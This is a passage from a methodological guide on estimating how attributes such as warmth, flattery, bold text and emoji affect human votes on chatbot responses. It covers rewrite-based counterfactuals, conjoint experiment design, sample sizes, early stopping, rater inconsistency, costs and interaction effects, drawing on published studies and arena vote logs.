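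If an attribute's effect depends on whether the text has errors, RATE's estimate can be accurate for the rewrites but not for the original answers. Suppose that warmth adds 3 points to the score of a sloppy answer and 1 point to that of a polished one. Both rewrites are polished, so RATE's estimate is 1 point, even if most of the original answers were sloppy. That may be acceptable to a developer whose model rarely makes typos.

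Votes are also harder to use because effects may add on a score scale but don't add in win rates. Suppose an attribute adds 0.2 to a response's Bradley–Terry score, and rewriting adds 1 to the versions with and without it. Against a rival as good as the original, adding the attribute to the original would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 55%. Against the same rival, adding it to the rewritten version would raise the chance from 73% to 77%, a gain of less than 4 points. If raters compare the two rewrites with each other, the one with the attribute still wins 55% of the time, so a direct comparison is the simplest way to use RATE with votes.

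Some responses can't sensibly be given the attribute. When GPT-4o had to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, it produced one about whether the user wanted them "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues read the rewrites to look for such cases, and used only datasets in which the attribute made sense for every response.

### Adjusting for a model's internal representation

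Imai and Nakamura let the texts differ in many ways and adjust for the differences afterwards, using a neural network's summary of an open model's internal representation. The open model writes or repeats the texts. The researcher sets it to always produce the same output for the same input, and records the numbers it uses to represent each text. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, Imai and Nakamura use the 4,096 numbers attached to the last token. The researcher then shows respondents the texts at random. People or a fixed rule must code whether each text has the attribute, since the model may not have followed its instructions.

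Let $f_i$ be the summary of text $i$, let $T_i$ be 1 if the text has the attribute, and let $Y_i$ be the outcome. The neural network that produces the summary also predicts the outcome with the attribute, $\hat\mu_1(f_i)$, and without it, $\hat\mu_0(f_i)$. Another model estimates $\hat\pi(f_i)$, the probability that a text with this summary has the attribute. The estimated effect is the average over all texts of

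$$\hat\mu_1(f_i) - \hat\mu_0(f_i) + \frac{T_i\,(Y_i - \hat\mu_1(f_i))}{\hat\pi(f_i)} - \frac{(1 - T_i)(Y_i - \hat\mu_0(f_i))}{1 - \hat\pi(f_i)}$$

The difference between the two predictions is a first estimate. The fractions correct it with the network's errors on real outcomes, and they give a text more weight if its attribute value was unlikely given its summary. The researcher trains the models on one part of the data and applies the formula to another, so that overfitting doesn't bias the result.

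In simulations with invented outcomes for politicians' biographies, the method had little bias, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time, even with only 1,000 texts. But it and every other method Imai and Nakamura tried failed when the attribute and the confounder were topics that shared words such as "college" and "senator".

They also applied it to the biographies that voters had rated from 0 to 100. They estimated that military experience raised the rating by 4.9 points, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 8.6. Two methods that relied on BERT, an older language model, gave estimates of −4.3 and +45.7. Nobody knows the true effect, but an increase of 46 points on a 100-point scale is hard to believe.

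Imai and Nakamura's work on unstructured data includes a case where the true effect is roughly known. People see more violence in photographs of protests at night than in photographs of protests by day, but darkening the same scene shouldn't change the violence in it much. Adjusting for an image model's internal representation of the photographs cut the difference by more than half. The remaining difference could be a real effect of darkness or confounding that the method missed.

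For chatbot responses, the outcome could be whether the response beat another response drawn at random from a separate set. This design suits attributes that rewriting damages, as long as the researcher can collect votes on a thousand or more varied texts. It doesn't work when the variants lack overlap. For example, if every warm answer has emoji and no neutral answer does, the design can't separate the effect of warmth from the effect of emoji.

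### Keeping the variants realistic

Randomizing each attribute independently can produce combinations that no model would write, such as a one-sentence answer with four headers. Raters may vote against these answers because they look odd, and those votes will affect the average marginal component effect (AMCE) estimated for headers. The researcher can leave such combinations out, but then headers appear only in longer answers. Comparing all answers with headers to all answers without them would then mix the effect of headers with the effect of length, so the researcher must compare answers of the same length and average the results.

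Response variants can also exaggerate a realistic attribute. A researcher wants raters to notice the difference, but an answer that opens with three compliments may make them suspicious in a way that one compliment wouldn't. The effect of strong flattery is then a poor guide to the effect of the mild flattery that chatbots usually produce. One remedy is to measure how often and how strongly the attribute occurs in a sample of real responses and set the levels within that range.

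Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied whether people rely on a chatbot's answers to factual questions. They wrote correct and incorrect answers in both neutral and warm wording, which made four answers to each of six questions. Each of the 199 participants in the analysis had either the warm or the neutral chatbot throughout, and was meant to see three correct and three incorrect answers. Because warmth and correctness varied separately, the researchers could compare warm with neutral wording among correct answers and among incorrect ones.

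The researchers began with the neutral answers, sampling GPT-4.1 repeatedly until they had a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, both with working links. They then had a warm version of the chatbot rewrite these answers, because writing the warm ones from scratch could have changed the content. They edited the warm answers so that each opens with "Amazing question!", continues with emotional words and emoji, and ends with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. They also removed a few words or links where the correct and incorrect answers to a question differed too much in structure.

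This is careful work, but the warm and neutral answers still differ in several ways at once. The warm ones combine praise, emoji, emotional wording and an offer of more help, and their opening and closing lines make them longer. The comparison is a reasonable test of a warm chatbot persona, but it can't show which part matters. Participants also saw the same opening six times, and some may have come to read it as a formula. Because a model rewrote only the warm answers, it may have changed them in other ways too. Following RATE, the researchers could have had a model turn the warm answers back into neutral ones and used those as the neutral condition.

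Researchers can't change only a response's correctness, because an incorrect answer also makes a different claim. When asked which single animal had killed the most people, the chatbot named either the Champawat tigress or the *Anopheles* mosquito. The mosquito, the wrong answer, is also more familiar, and the evidence for it will differ. Matching the responses' length and number of links removes some of these differences. Averaging over many questions reduces the effect of accidental differences, but this study had only six questions. Averaging won't help if wrong answers are systematically more familiar, which is likely here because the researchers chose the most common misleading answer from search results.

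### Checks before collecting votes

Before paying for votes, the researcher should find out whether people notice the attribute. Yazan and colleagues asked participants to rate the chatbot's warmth after the task. The warm version averaged 5.66 and the neutral one 4.78, a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation. But the neutral chatbot also scored above the middle of the scale, so the study compared a fairly warm chatbot with a warmer one. An experimenter who learned this from a pilot could still make the neutral answers plainer. It is better to ask people who won't vote in the main experiment, since asking about warmth draws attention to it.

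People may notice an attribute even when something else is the main difference. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested for this in SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 prompts that Meta built to measure inappropriate agreement with users. A model had written each prompt to use one of seven tactics to press for agreement. For 210 of the prompts, the researchers hid the intended tactic and had two other models rate all seven and choose the dominant one. Both judges detected the intended tactic in 75.7% of these prompts and called it clear in 51.9%, but they agreed that it was dominant in only 23.3%.

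| Intended tactic | Both detected it | Both called it clear | Both called it dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social authority | 100.0% | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| Flattery | 100.0% | 86.7% | 30.0% |
| Emotional pressure | 86.7% | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| Situational pressure | 80.0% | 56.7% | 36.7% |
| Persistence | 76.7% | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| Rhetorical framing | 66.7% | 56.7% | 6.7% |
| Hostility | 20.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% |

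Each row covers only 30 prompts, and the judges agreed on the dominant tactic, intended or not, in just 44.8% of prompts, so the intended tactic was dominant in about half of the cases where they agreed. Even so, the labels are a poor basis for comparing tactics. If hostility is present in a fifth of the "hostile" prompts and has an effect of 10 points, comparing prompts by label would show an effect of about 2 points. Flattery is always present in the "flattery" prompts, but usually alongside another tactic that at least one judge found stronger. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore use the labels to balance their set of prompts and don't treat them as separate causes. Their main comparisons present the same prompt in different contexts, so they don't depend on the labels.

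The same audit works for response variants. The researcher shows people both versions without naming the attribute, asks what the biggest difference is, and counts how often they name the intended attribute. If most people say that one version is longer, raters may also notice length more than the intended attribute.

The remaining check is whether anything besides the attribute changed. Software can compare the versions' length, formatting, sentence length and spelling. With RATE, the researcher should compare the two rewrites and look for other differences that vary with the attribute. It also helps to have a few raters compare each original with its second rewrite. The two should have the same level of the attribute, so a consistent preference for either one reveals off-target changes that would bias a single-rewrite comparison.

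Changes of meaning are harder to detect. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) made one change in each of 80 passages, such as replacing "often" with "always", and asked four models whether the meaning had stayed the same. The models saw the change either by itself or in a passage whose other sentences had been reworded. A third condition added a short checklist to the reworded passage, covering changes in claims, certainty, frequency and scope. The table shows how often each model wrongly approved the altered passage.

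| Judge | Change alone | Change in a reworded passage | Reworded passage with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

A model that reliably catches a changed word may therefore miss it in a full rewrite, and experimenters usually have full rewrites. In one case DeepSeek labeled the shift from "often" to "always" minor and approved the passage. The checklist takes little effort and is clearly worth using, though it may also make a model reject good rewrites. GLM, using the checklist, rejected 8 of 77 passages in which only a heading had changed.

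Human readers can also disagree about whether a rewrite keeps the original's meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), annotators judged that 81.8% of model rewrites did, but they agreed poorly on which ones (a kappa of 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Several people should therefore read each pair in the sample.

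The researcher should discard failed pairs before anyone votes, and report how many there were. A researcher who discards them afterwards could keep the pairs that gave the expected result. Filtering before the vote still changes what the estimate covers, because the remaining pairs come from answers in which the attribute was easy to change. If half of the attempts to remove flattery fail, the experiment measures the effect of flattery only in answers where a model could remove it cleanly.

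## Running the randomized experiment and paying for it

Once the variants are ready, the researcher must decide which ones each rater will compare, how many votes to collect and how to analyse the votes. Suppose a developer wants to know how bold text, lists, emoji, an opening compliment, a worked example and a closing offer of more help affect votes on answers to everyday questions. Each of these six attributes is either present or absent, so every answer has 64 possible versions.

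### Setting up the comparisons

Brauner's survey platform allows at most six attributes with two to four levels each, on the grounds that more would tire respondents and require a much larger sample. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which extra attributes and tasks added little mental effort. In a table, each attribute adds a row to read, but an emoji hardly lengthens a written answer, so with chatbot responses the limit is more likely to be how many changes a rewriting model can make cleanly at once.

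Extra levels make the experiment more expensive because, if all levels are equally common, the number of comparisons needed to measure one level against another is proportional to the number of levels. Testing four strengths of flattery therefore takes twice as many comparisons as testing flattery against no flattery.

Before collecting any votes, the researcher also sets how often each attribute appears. Giving each one a 50% chance provides the most information, because two responses then differ in it half the time. If only 10% of responses had emoji, as might happen in real use, just 18% of pairs would differ in emoji, and the same precision would take nearly three times as many comparisons. It is usually cheaper to give each attribute a 50% chance and reweight the results to a realistic mix.

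For each comparison, software picks a prompt, draws two versions of its answer and randomizes which one appears on the left. It also shuffles the order of prompts for each rater. The developer could use 500 prompts with four randomly drawn versions each, which gives 2,000 texts and 3,000 possible pairs. Using many prompts matters as much as using many raters, because a handful of prompts may suit lists or worked examples unusually well.

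Small pilots can reveal problems that are hard to anticipate. Before an experiment on chatbot tone, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (*Mind the Style*, 2026) ran three pilots with ten people each. Some participants tried to guess the answer without properly using the chatbot, so the researchers required at least three exchanges. In a voting experiment, a pilot can similarly show how long an honest comparison takes and whether anyone votes without reading the responses.

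### From votes to the AMCE

A linear regression with one row per vote estimates all six effects together:

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2} + c + \sum_j \beta_j\,(a_j - b_j) + \varepsilon$$

$V$ is 1 if the rater chooses the response on the left and 0 otherwise. $a_j$ is 1 if that response has attribute $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $b_j$ is defined the same way for the response on the right. The constant $c$ reflects any general preference for the left side, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of $V$ that the regression doesn't explain. If the software draws the attributes independently, $\beta_j$ estimates the AMCE of attribute $j$. If bold text wins 55% of the comparisons in which only one response has it, its coefficient is 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

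Many conjoint studies instead use two rows per vote, one for each option. Clayton and colleagues argue against this because the second row only repeats the information in the first. Analysts who use two rows then have to correct for the dependence between them.

Votes by the same rater are correlated even when each vote has its own row, so the analyst should cluster the standard errors by rater. In effect, the software adds up the regression's errors for each rater and measures how much these totals vary between raters. Clustering changes the confidence intervals but not the estimates.

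### How many comparisons to collect

For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{(p - 0.5)^2}$$

pairs that differ in the attribute. Here $p$ is the win rate of the version that has it. The 1.96 keeps false positives to 5%, the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection, and 0.25 is the variance of a nearly even vote.

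| Win rate to detect | Pairs for one attribute | Six attributes, tested one at a time | Six attributes, randomized together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 784 | 4,704 | 1,568 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 29,400 | 9,800 |
| 50.5% | 78,400 | 470,400 | 156,800 |

Randomizing the attributes together saves two thirds of the votes, because a typical pair differs in three of the six attributes and its vote counts towards all three estimates.

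The required sample depends far more on the size of the effect than on the design, since halving the effect quadruples the sample. Hung and colleagues cite a review of 15 influential conjoint experiments that found a median AMCE of 5 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 55%. Formatting effects may well be smaller. With length controlled, the LMSYS coefficient for bold text corresponded to about half a point in an even battle, and the Compar:IA estimate to about 2.6 points. These figures are for one unit on the researchers' scales, not for removing all the bold text from an answer, but they suggest that an experiment with 1,568 comparisons could easily miss the effect of bold text.

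The table also assumes that every vote is independent and decisive, and that nothing else about the responses matters much. Suppose that individual raters' win rates for lists vary around the average with a standard deviation of 10 points. Two votes by the same rater on pairs that differ in lists then have a correlation of about $0.1^2/0.25 = 0.04$. If each rater casts $m$ such votes, the sample has to grow by a factor of

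$$1 + 0.04\,(m - 1)$$

A rater who makes ten comparisons sees about five that differ in lists, so the factor is 1.16 and the number of pairs rises from 784 to 909. With 100 comparisons per rater, the factor is 2.96 and the number rises to about 2,300. Recruiting more raters for shorter sessions is therefore usually worth the extra effort.

If raters can call a tie and do so 20% of the time, the experiment needs about 980 pairs instead of 784, whether the researcher drops the ties or counts each as half a win. This assumes the version with the attribute still wins 55% of the votes that aren't ties. Removing the tie option avoids losing votes to ties, but raters who see no difference will then vote at random, which shrinks the measured effect.

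Other attributes add little noise, since the variance of a vote can't exceed 0.25, but a strong one can make a weak one harder to detect. Suppose one response in each pair is correct and the other wrong, and the correct one normally wins 80% of the time. In a Bradley–Terry model, an attribute that would win 55% of votes between equally correct responses then wins only 53.2%, averaged over pairs where the correct response has it and pairs where the wrong one does. Detecting it would take about 1,900 differing pairs. Keeping correctness the same in both responses avoids this at no extra cost.

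With six attributes, the researcher also has to correct for multiple tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by six. This raises the 1.96 in the formula to 2.64 and the number of comparisons needed from 1,568 to about 2,420. Multiplying by the clustering factor for ten comparisons per rater gives about 2,810 comparisons, or 281 raters.

Researchers sometimes collect several votes on each pair and count the majority. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) collected three judgements on each of 100 counterfactual pairs for each of five attributes, or 1,500 in all. That suited their purpose of comparing models' choices with a human verdict on each pair. It is an inefficient way to estimate an average effect if raters mostly agree about each pair, because the second and third votes then add little. With 100 majority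 verdicts, a researcher has an 80% chance of detecting an attribute's effect only if the response with that attribute wins about 64% of pairs. If the same 300 votes covered 300 different pairs, 58% would be enough.

Majority votes also exaggerate effects. If every rater independently chose the version with the attribute 55% of the time, a majority of three raters would choose it 57.5% of the time. A win rate based on majorities therefore can't be compared directly with one based on single votes, such as those in an arena.

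### Stopping early

Ordinary significance tests aren't valid if the experimenter checks results as they arrive and stops once an effect looks significant. This is tempting with paid raters, who often finish within hours. Molitor and colleagues simulated conjoint experiments in which no attribute had any effect and tested the results after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. By the end, the ordinary test had produced a false positive in about 35% of the simulations instead of 5%.

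They propose anytime-valid inference, which allows the researcher to look as often as they like. It turns the usual test statistic into a running measure of evidence, $E$, against the hypothesis of no effect. If there really is no effect, the chance that $E$ ever reaches 20 is at most about 5%, however often the researcher checks. For one attribute and a large number of raters, their formula is close to

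$$E \approx \sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + G}}\; \exp\!\left(\frac{t^2}{2} \cdot \frac{G}{\lambda + G}\right)$$

$G$ is the number of raters so far, $t$ is the estimate divided by its clustered standard error, and $\lambda$ is a constant that determines the sample size at which the test is most sensitive. The researcher must set $\lambda$ before looking at any results. The best $\lambda$ for a planned sample is roughly an eighth of the planned number of raters. With that choice, $E$ reaches 20 at the planned sample size when $t$ is about 3.04. The threshold for an ordinary test is 1.96, so the anytime-valid interval is about 55% wider.

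In simulations based on typical political conjoint experiments, Molitor and colleagues found that data collection frequently had at least a 50% chance of stopping early, and that this often reduced the planned sample by more than 25% on average. When the true effect was twice as large as the researcher had planned for, the reduction was about 65%.

An anytime-valid test is less likely than a fixed experiment to detect an effect that is no larger than expected. If the fixed experiment had an 80% chance of detecting it, the anytime-valid test would have about a 41% chance of passing its higher threshold at the planned sample size, plus some chance of having passed it earlier. To keep the 80% chance, the researcher must be prepared to collect up to 1.9 times as many votes. For a win rate of 55%, that means about 1,500 differing pairs instead of 784. Molitor and colleagues also reanalysed an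 experiment in which 18,021 Europeans chose between asylum seekers. Ordinary intervals excluded zero for 24 of the 27 effects, while anytime-valid intervals excluded it for 20.

Early stopping is therefore much more useful to a developer who can afford a large sample but suspects that the effects are big than to one with a small, fixed budget. Some effects also take many more respondents to detect than others. In the asylum experiment, the applicant's reason for migrating passed the threshold after about 400 respondents, while coming from Syria took about 5,800. Stopping at the first significant attribute reveals little about the others. It also tends to overestimate that attribute's effect, because a chance run of votes that inflates the estimate makes stopping more likely. Molitor and colleagues suggest stopping only when the estimate is both significant and precise.

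If the researcher only needs a precise estimate, there is little need for monitoring. The width of an interval for votes depends almost entirely on the number of votes, so the researcher can calculate the sample size in advance and use an ordinary interval, which is narrower than an anytime-valid one. An interval of plus or minus 2 points requires about 2,400 differing pairs if it is ordinary and 5,760 if it is anytime-valid.

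### Correcting for inconsistent raters

Raters sometimes give different answers to the same question. Clayton and colleagues reran eight published political conjoint experiments and repeated each respondent's first task at the end, with the left and right options swapped. Respondents chose the same option 73% to 81% of the time, although only a few moments had passed.

To correct for this, they assume that each respondent has a true preference but reports the opposite with probability $\tau$. Two answers to the same question agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the repeat rate is

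$$r = (1 - \tau)^2 + \tau^2 = 1 - 2\tau(1 - \tau)$$

which gives

$$\tau = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 2(1 - r)}}{2}$$

If a share $\rho$ of raters truly prefers the bold version, the share who vote for it is

$$\rho(1 - \tau) + (1 - \rho)\tau = \tau + \rho(1 - 2\tau)$$

Any measured difference between two such shares is therefore $1 - 2\tau$ times its true size, so dividing the estimated AMCE by $1 - 2\tau$ corrects the estimate. The last column of the table shows how much larger the sample has to be than it would if the same raters never made mistakes.

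| Repeat rate | Error rate | Measured effect as a share of the true one | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 89% | × 1.25 |
| 80% | 11% | 77% | × 1.7 |
| 75% | 15% | 71% | × 2 |
| 68% | 20% | 60% | × 2.8 |
| 60% | 28% | 45% | × 5 |

The correction increases the estimate but also widens its interval, so the estimate is no more certain. The researcher needs the larger sample only if the planned effect was on true preferences. If 55% was a guess about actual votes, it already includes the errors.

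Clayton and colleagues recommend the same repeated task for new experiments. It adds one comparison per rater, and none of their 9,472 respondents reported noticing the repetition. Raters may be more likely to notice it with chatbot responses, because people probably remember a striking paragraph better than a table of attributes. A rater who remembers their first vote and repeats it looks more consistent than they are.

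A more serious problem is the assumption that errors are unrelated to the attributes. Clayton and colleagues found no systematic relationship between the two in realistic political comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, however, raters of chatbot responses repeated their votes less often when they had first called one response only slightly better. If this difference is real, raters make more errors on close pairs, and two versions of an answer that differ only in emoji are extremely close. Some raters may have no preference between them, in which case the correction has no preference to recover.

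The repeat rate also has to be measured precisely. In that study, the overall rate was 68% across 75 comparisons. Sampling error alone means the true rate could be between about 57% and 79%, so the true effect could be 1.3 to 2.6 times the measured one. With 281 raters and a repeat rate of 75%, the range would be roughly 1.3 to 1.6.

It makes sense to report both estimates. A developer who wants to predict how a change will do in an arena needs the uncorrected one, because arena users make mistakes too. The corrected one is closer to what raters prefer, if the assumptions hold.

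### What the experiment costs

Rewriting is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid $60 for two rewrites of each of 25,000 film reviews, or about a tenth of a cent per rewrite. They used a GPT-4o model from August 2024, which cost $1.25 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. At those prices, a rewrite with 500 tokens read and 500 written costs about a third of a cent.

Raters cost much more. Derner and colleagues recruited participants on Prolific and aimed to pay them $12 an hour, in line with the platform's guidelines. If reading and comparing two responses takes three minutes, each vote costs 60 cents. The table applies these figures to the experiment with six attributes. It allows for six rewrites of each of the 2,000 texts and assumes that a reader also takes three minutes to compare a rewrite with its original.

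| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 12,000 rewrites | $38 |
| Checking every text, with two readers | 4,000 readings | $2,400 |
| Votes | 2,810 | $1,686 |
| One repeated comparison per rater | 281 | $169 |
| Total | | $4,293 |

Checking the variants costs more than collecting the votes. If software checks length and formatting, and two readers check only a random sample of 300 texts, checking costs $360 and the total falls to about $2,250. This is riskier because nobody will have read most of the variants for changes of meaning. The token price hardly matters, because rewriting would still cost far less than the votes even if it were ten times as expensive.

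These totals leave out the platform's fee and the researcher's time, and raters with medical or legal training would expect much higher pay. The budget still depends most on the size of the effect. Planning for a win rate of 52% instead of 55% multiplies the number of votes by 6.25 and raises their cost from about $1,700 to $10,500.

### What a log costs

Someone who already has a log can fit a style-control regression on a laptop for almost nothing. Labeling attributes such as politeness costs a little more, because the analyst needs some human labels to correct the model's. At one minute per label and the same hourly rate, 1,000 human labels would cost about $200.

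Collecting the log is the expensive part. Arena users vote for free, but the site has to attract them and pay for the models' answers. An analyst who can download the 137,000 votes in the Compar:IA analysis saves about $82,000 compared with buying them at 60 cents each. No ordinary research budget would cover enough votes to detect an effect of half a point.

A vote from a log often provides less information than one from an experiment. If an attribute has a correlation of 0.9 with the other attributes in the regression, 137,000 battles give an estimate of its separate effect only about as precise as 26,000 would if the attributes were unrelated. If some combinations of attributes never appear in the log, more votes on the same kinds of responses don't help, but an experimenter can create the missing combinations for a few thousand dollars.

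An arena operator could add a randomized experiment to the votes its site already collects by using software to remove the bold markers from a random half of the answers before users see them. Attributes that require rewriting the answer would be harder to randomize, because users would have to wait for the rewrite and nobody could check it first.

### Simulated raters

Raters are a large part of the cost, so researchers might want to replace them with language models. Hung and colleagues tested five models on 13 versions of the published experiments, giving each simulated respondent a real participant's demographic details and the same choices to make. Every model chose each level of an attribute about as often as people did, but the simulated respondents often got the sizes of effects wrong, and no model reliably predicted individual participants' choices.

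The typical error in the simulated AMCEs was often more than 5 points, as large as the median effect in the review the paper cites. The results also differed between the models used to simulate respondents, often by more than sampling error could explain. The models may even have had an advantage, because their training data could have included published results.

This makes simulated raters a poor basis for choosing a sample size. If the simulated AMCE is 10 points and the real one is 5, the experiment will have a quarter of the votes it needs. Hung and colleagues see a use for simulated raters in pilots, to check whether a design produces broadly plausible results before anyone pays for human votes. A simulation can also reveal software faults, such as an attribute that the survey never displays. Newer models may do better, but finding out would require human votes on the same kind of response.

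### Live chats with a randomized style

Another option is to randomize a chatbot's style and let people use it. Derner and colleagues had 312 people chat with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that helped them find an embassy on a map. It was friendly with 155 of them and direct with the other 157. On a satisfaction scale from 19 to 133, the friendly version averaged 101.9 and the direct version 95.9. Users of the friendly version also found the right building more often (76% against 62%, with a 95% interval of 4 to 24 points for the difference).

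The two groups did not differ significantly in how natural or helpful they found the chatbot, or in whether they would rather have asked a human. Because each person used only one version, this doesn't show that people had no preference between the styles. The study could also have missed small differences. With about 156 people per group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller.

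The result also doesn't isolate the effect of tone. The friendly chatbot wrote longer messages, added local tips and repeated instructions when users seemed confused, and the repetition alone could have helped people find the embassy. A third group, 158 people who followed written directions without a chatbot, did best.

A live chat can measure things that a vote can't, such as whether the user completes a task. It is a good way to test a whole style instruction in the setting where people will use it. It is an expensive way to study single attributes, because each person provides one outcome instead of ten votes. Detecting a 5-point difference in task success around the rates in this study would take nearly 2,700 people. At $12 an hour and ten minutes each, comparing two styles would cost about $5,400.

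## Effects that depend on the response, the prompt or the rater

An experiment with six attributes produces six average effects, and a style-control regression produces one coefficient per attribute. Even a correct average can mislead a developer if, for example, bold text helps some answers and hurts others, or if some raters like it and others don't.

### The mix of responses behind an average

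Suppose bold text adds 10 points to the win rate of long answers and takes 2 points off the win rate of short ones. Its average effect is +4 points in an experiment where half the answers are long, but +7.6 points for a chatbot if 80% of its real answers are long.

De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, split this kind of gap into two factors. In the example, the effect of bold text differs by 12 points between long and short answers, and the share of long answers differs by 30 percentage points between the experiment and real use. Their product is the 3.6-point gap. A researcher therefore only needs to account for attributes that change the effect of bold text and are also more or less common in the experiment than in real use.

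Political scientists have mostly ignored the problem. In 88% of the conjoint articles that de la Cuesta and colleagues reviewed, every level of every attribute was equally likely. To see how much this matters, they reanalysed an experiment by Ono and Burden in which 1,583 people each judged ten pairs of candidates. Being a woman had almost no effect on a congressional candidate's chances (−0.09 points). But two thirds of the invented Republicans were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, compared with 3 of the 296 real Republican legislators. When the researchers reweighted the candidates to resemble the real Congress, being a woman hurt Republican candidates and helped Democratic ones. For presidential candidates, reweighting changed little because gender hardly interacted with the other attributes.

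The most direct remedy is to give the experiment's responses the same combinations of attributes as real ones. Political scientists often lack data on how attributes combine, but a developer can generate a few thousand answers and count how often each combination occurs. If only the frequency of each attribute is known, the researcher can draw each one separately at that frequency, and the estimate is correct as long as no three attributes interact. To study bold text alone, the most precise design is usually to give bold text a 50% chance and draw everything else from the real mix.

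If the votes are already in, the researcher can weight each response by how common its combination is in real use, divided by how common it was in the experiment. In the example, long answers get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and short ones 0.4. Unequal weights make the estimate less precise, as if the sample had shrunk to

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

where $w$ is the weight of each response. Here 1,000 responses are worth about 735. If five attributes each needed a shift of this size, they would be worth about 215. Giving every attribute a 50% chance and reweighting later is therefore only cheap when few attributes need it.

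The developer also has to decide which mix matters. If they plan to train the chatbot to be brief, so that only 30% of its answers are long, the effect of bold text will fall from +7.6 to +1.6. The mix can also be hypothetical. Using an experiment on party loyalty, De la Cuesta and colleagues built one mix in which voters see each additional fact about a candidate 20% of the time and another in which they see it 80% of the time.

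### Defining and testing an interaction

Two attributes interact when the effect of one depends on the other. These invented win rates match the example, with each kind of answer equally common:

| Answer | Win rate | Predicted from the average effects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, plain | 46% | 43% | +3 |
| Short, bold | 44% | 47% | −3 |
| Long, plain | 50% | 53% | −3 |
| Long, bold | 60% | 57% | +3 |

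The average effect is 4 points for bold text and 10 for length. The conventional measure of their interaction is the effect of bold text in long answers minus its effect in short ones, or 10 − (−2) = 12 points. Egami and Imai (2019), in *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments*, propose a different measure, the average marginal interaction effect (AMIE), which compares each combination with what the average effects predict:

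$$\pi(a, b;\, a_0, b_0) = \tau(a, b;\, a_0, b_0) - \psi_A(a;\, a_0) - \psi_B(b;\, b_0)$$

Here $\tau$ is the effect of changing the combination of attributes from $(a_0, b_0)$ to $(a, b)$, and $\psi_A$ and $\psi_B$ are the average effects of changing each attribute. Changing a long answer from plain to bold adds 10 points. Bold text adds 4 on average and length hasn't changed, so the AMIE is 10 − 4 = 6. In short answers, bold text subtracts 2 points, so the AMIE is −2 − 4 = −6.

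With two levels per attribute, both measures contain the same information. They differ when attributes have several levels and no natural reference, as when tone can be warm, neutral or blunt and layout can be prose, a list or headed sections. The conventional measure then needs a reference combination, and it is zero by definition for every combination that shares a level with the reference. Choosing a different reference can change which interactions look largest. Differences between AMIEs don't depend on the reference, but they do depend on the mix of attributes, as average effects do.

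A researcher can estimate interactions by adding terms to the regression for the six-attribute experiment:

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2} + c + \sum_j \beta_j\,(a_j - b_j) + \sum_{j<k} \gamma_{jk}\,(a_j a_k - b_j b_k) + \varepsilon$$

The product $a_j a_k$ is 1 if the left-hand response has both attributes, and $b_j b_k$ is 1 if the right-hand response does. In the example, $\gamma$ for bold text and length is 0.12. The coefficient $\beta$ for bold text is now −0.02. This is the effect of bold text in short answers, but it is easy to mistake for the average effect. Subtracting each attribute's mean before multiplying makes $\beta$ the average effect again.

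Interactions take more comparisons to detect than average effects. The six-attribute design needs 1,568 comparisons to detect an average effect of 5 points and 6,272 to detect an interaction of the same size. The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of attributes and levels. Six attributes form 15 pairs, and if none of them interact, 15 independent tests at the 5% level still have a 54% chance of producing at least one false positive. A Bonferroni correction for 15 tests raises the sample needed to detect a 5-point interaction from 6,272 comparisons to about 11,400. With four levels per attribute, each pair has nine separate interactions, which makes 135 in all and would require a stricter correction.

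Testing one or two likely interactions, named before the votes are collected, takes fewer votes than searching for every interaction. A researcher without such a hypothesis can start with an F-test of whether a pair of attributes interacts at all. Egami and Imai also use a penalized regression, which merges similar levels and drops interactions that contribute little to prediction. They applied it to an experiment in Uganda in which 544 people each judged three pairs of presidential candidates. Sharing the voter's ethnicity added 5.3 points to a candidate's support on average, but 10.7 for a member of parliament with a good record and almost nothing for one without. The regression kept this interaction in nearly all of 5,000 resampled datasets. That frequency measures stability and is not a p-value, so an interaction found this way should still be tested on new votes.

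### Interactions in the Compar:IA votes

Arena logs have far more votes, which should make interactions easier to find. Zilinskas and colleagues tested all ten pairs of their five formatting attributes, but no interaction survived the correction for multiple tests. The estimated interaction between bold text and headers was −3.8%, with an interval from −9.6% to +1.1%. The average association for headers was only 9.1%, so the interval includes an interaction of about the same size.

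The interval is wide despite the 137,113 battles because many answers have no headers or code blocks, and those that do usually have bold text too. Estimating whether headers change the effect of bold text requires headed answers both with and without bold text. If there are only a few hundred of the rarer kind, the other battles add little information. The researchers acknowledge that their check has limited power for this reason.

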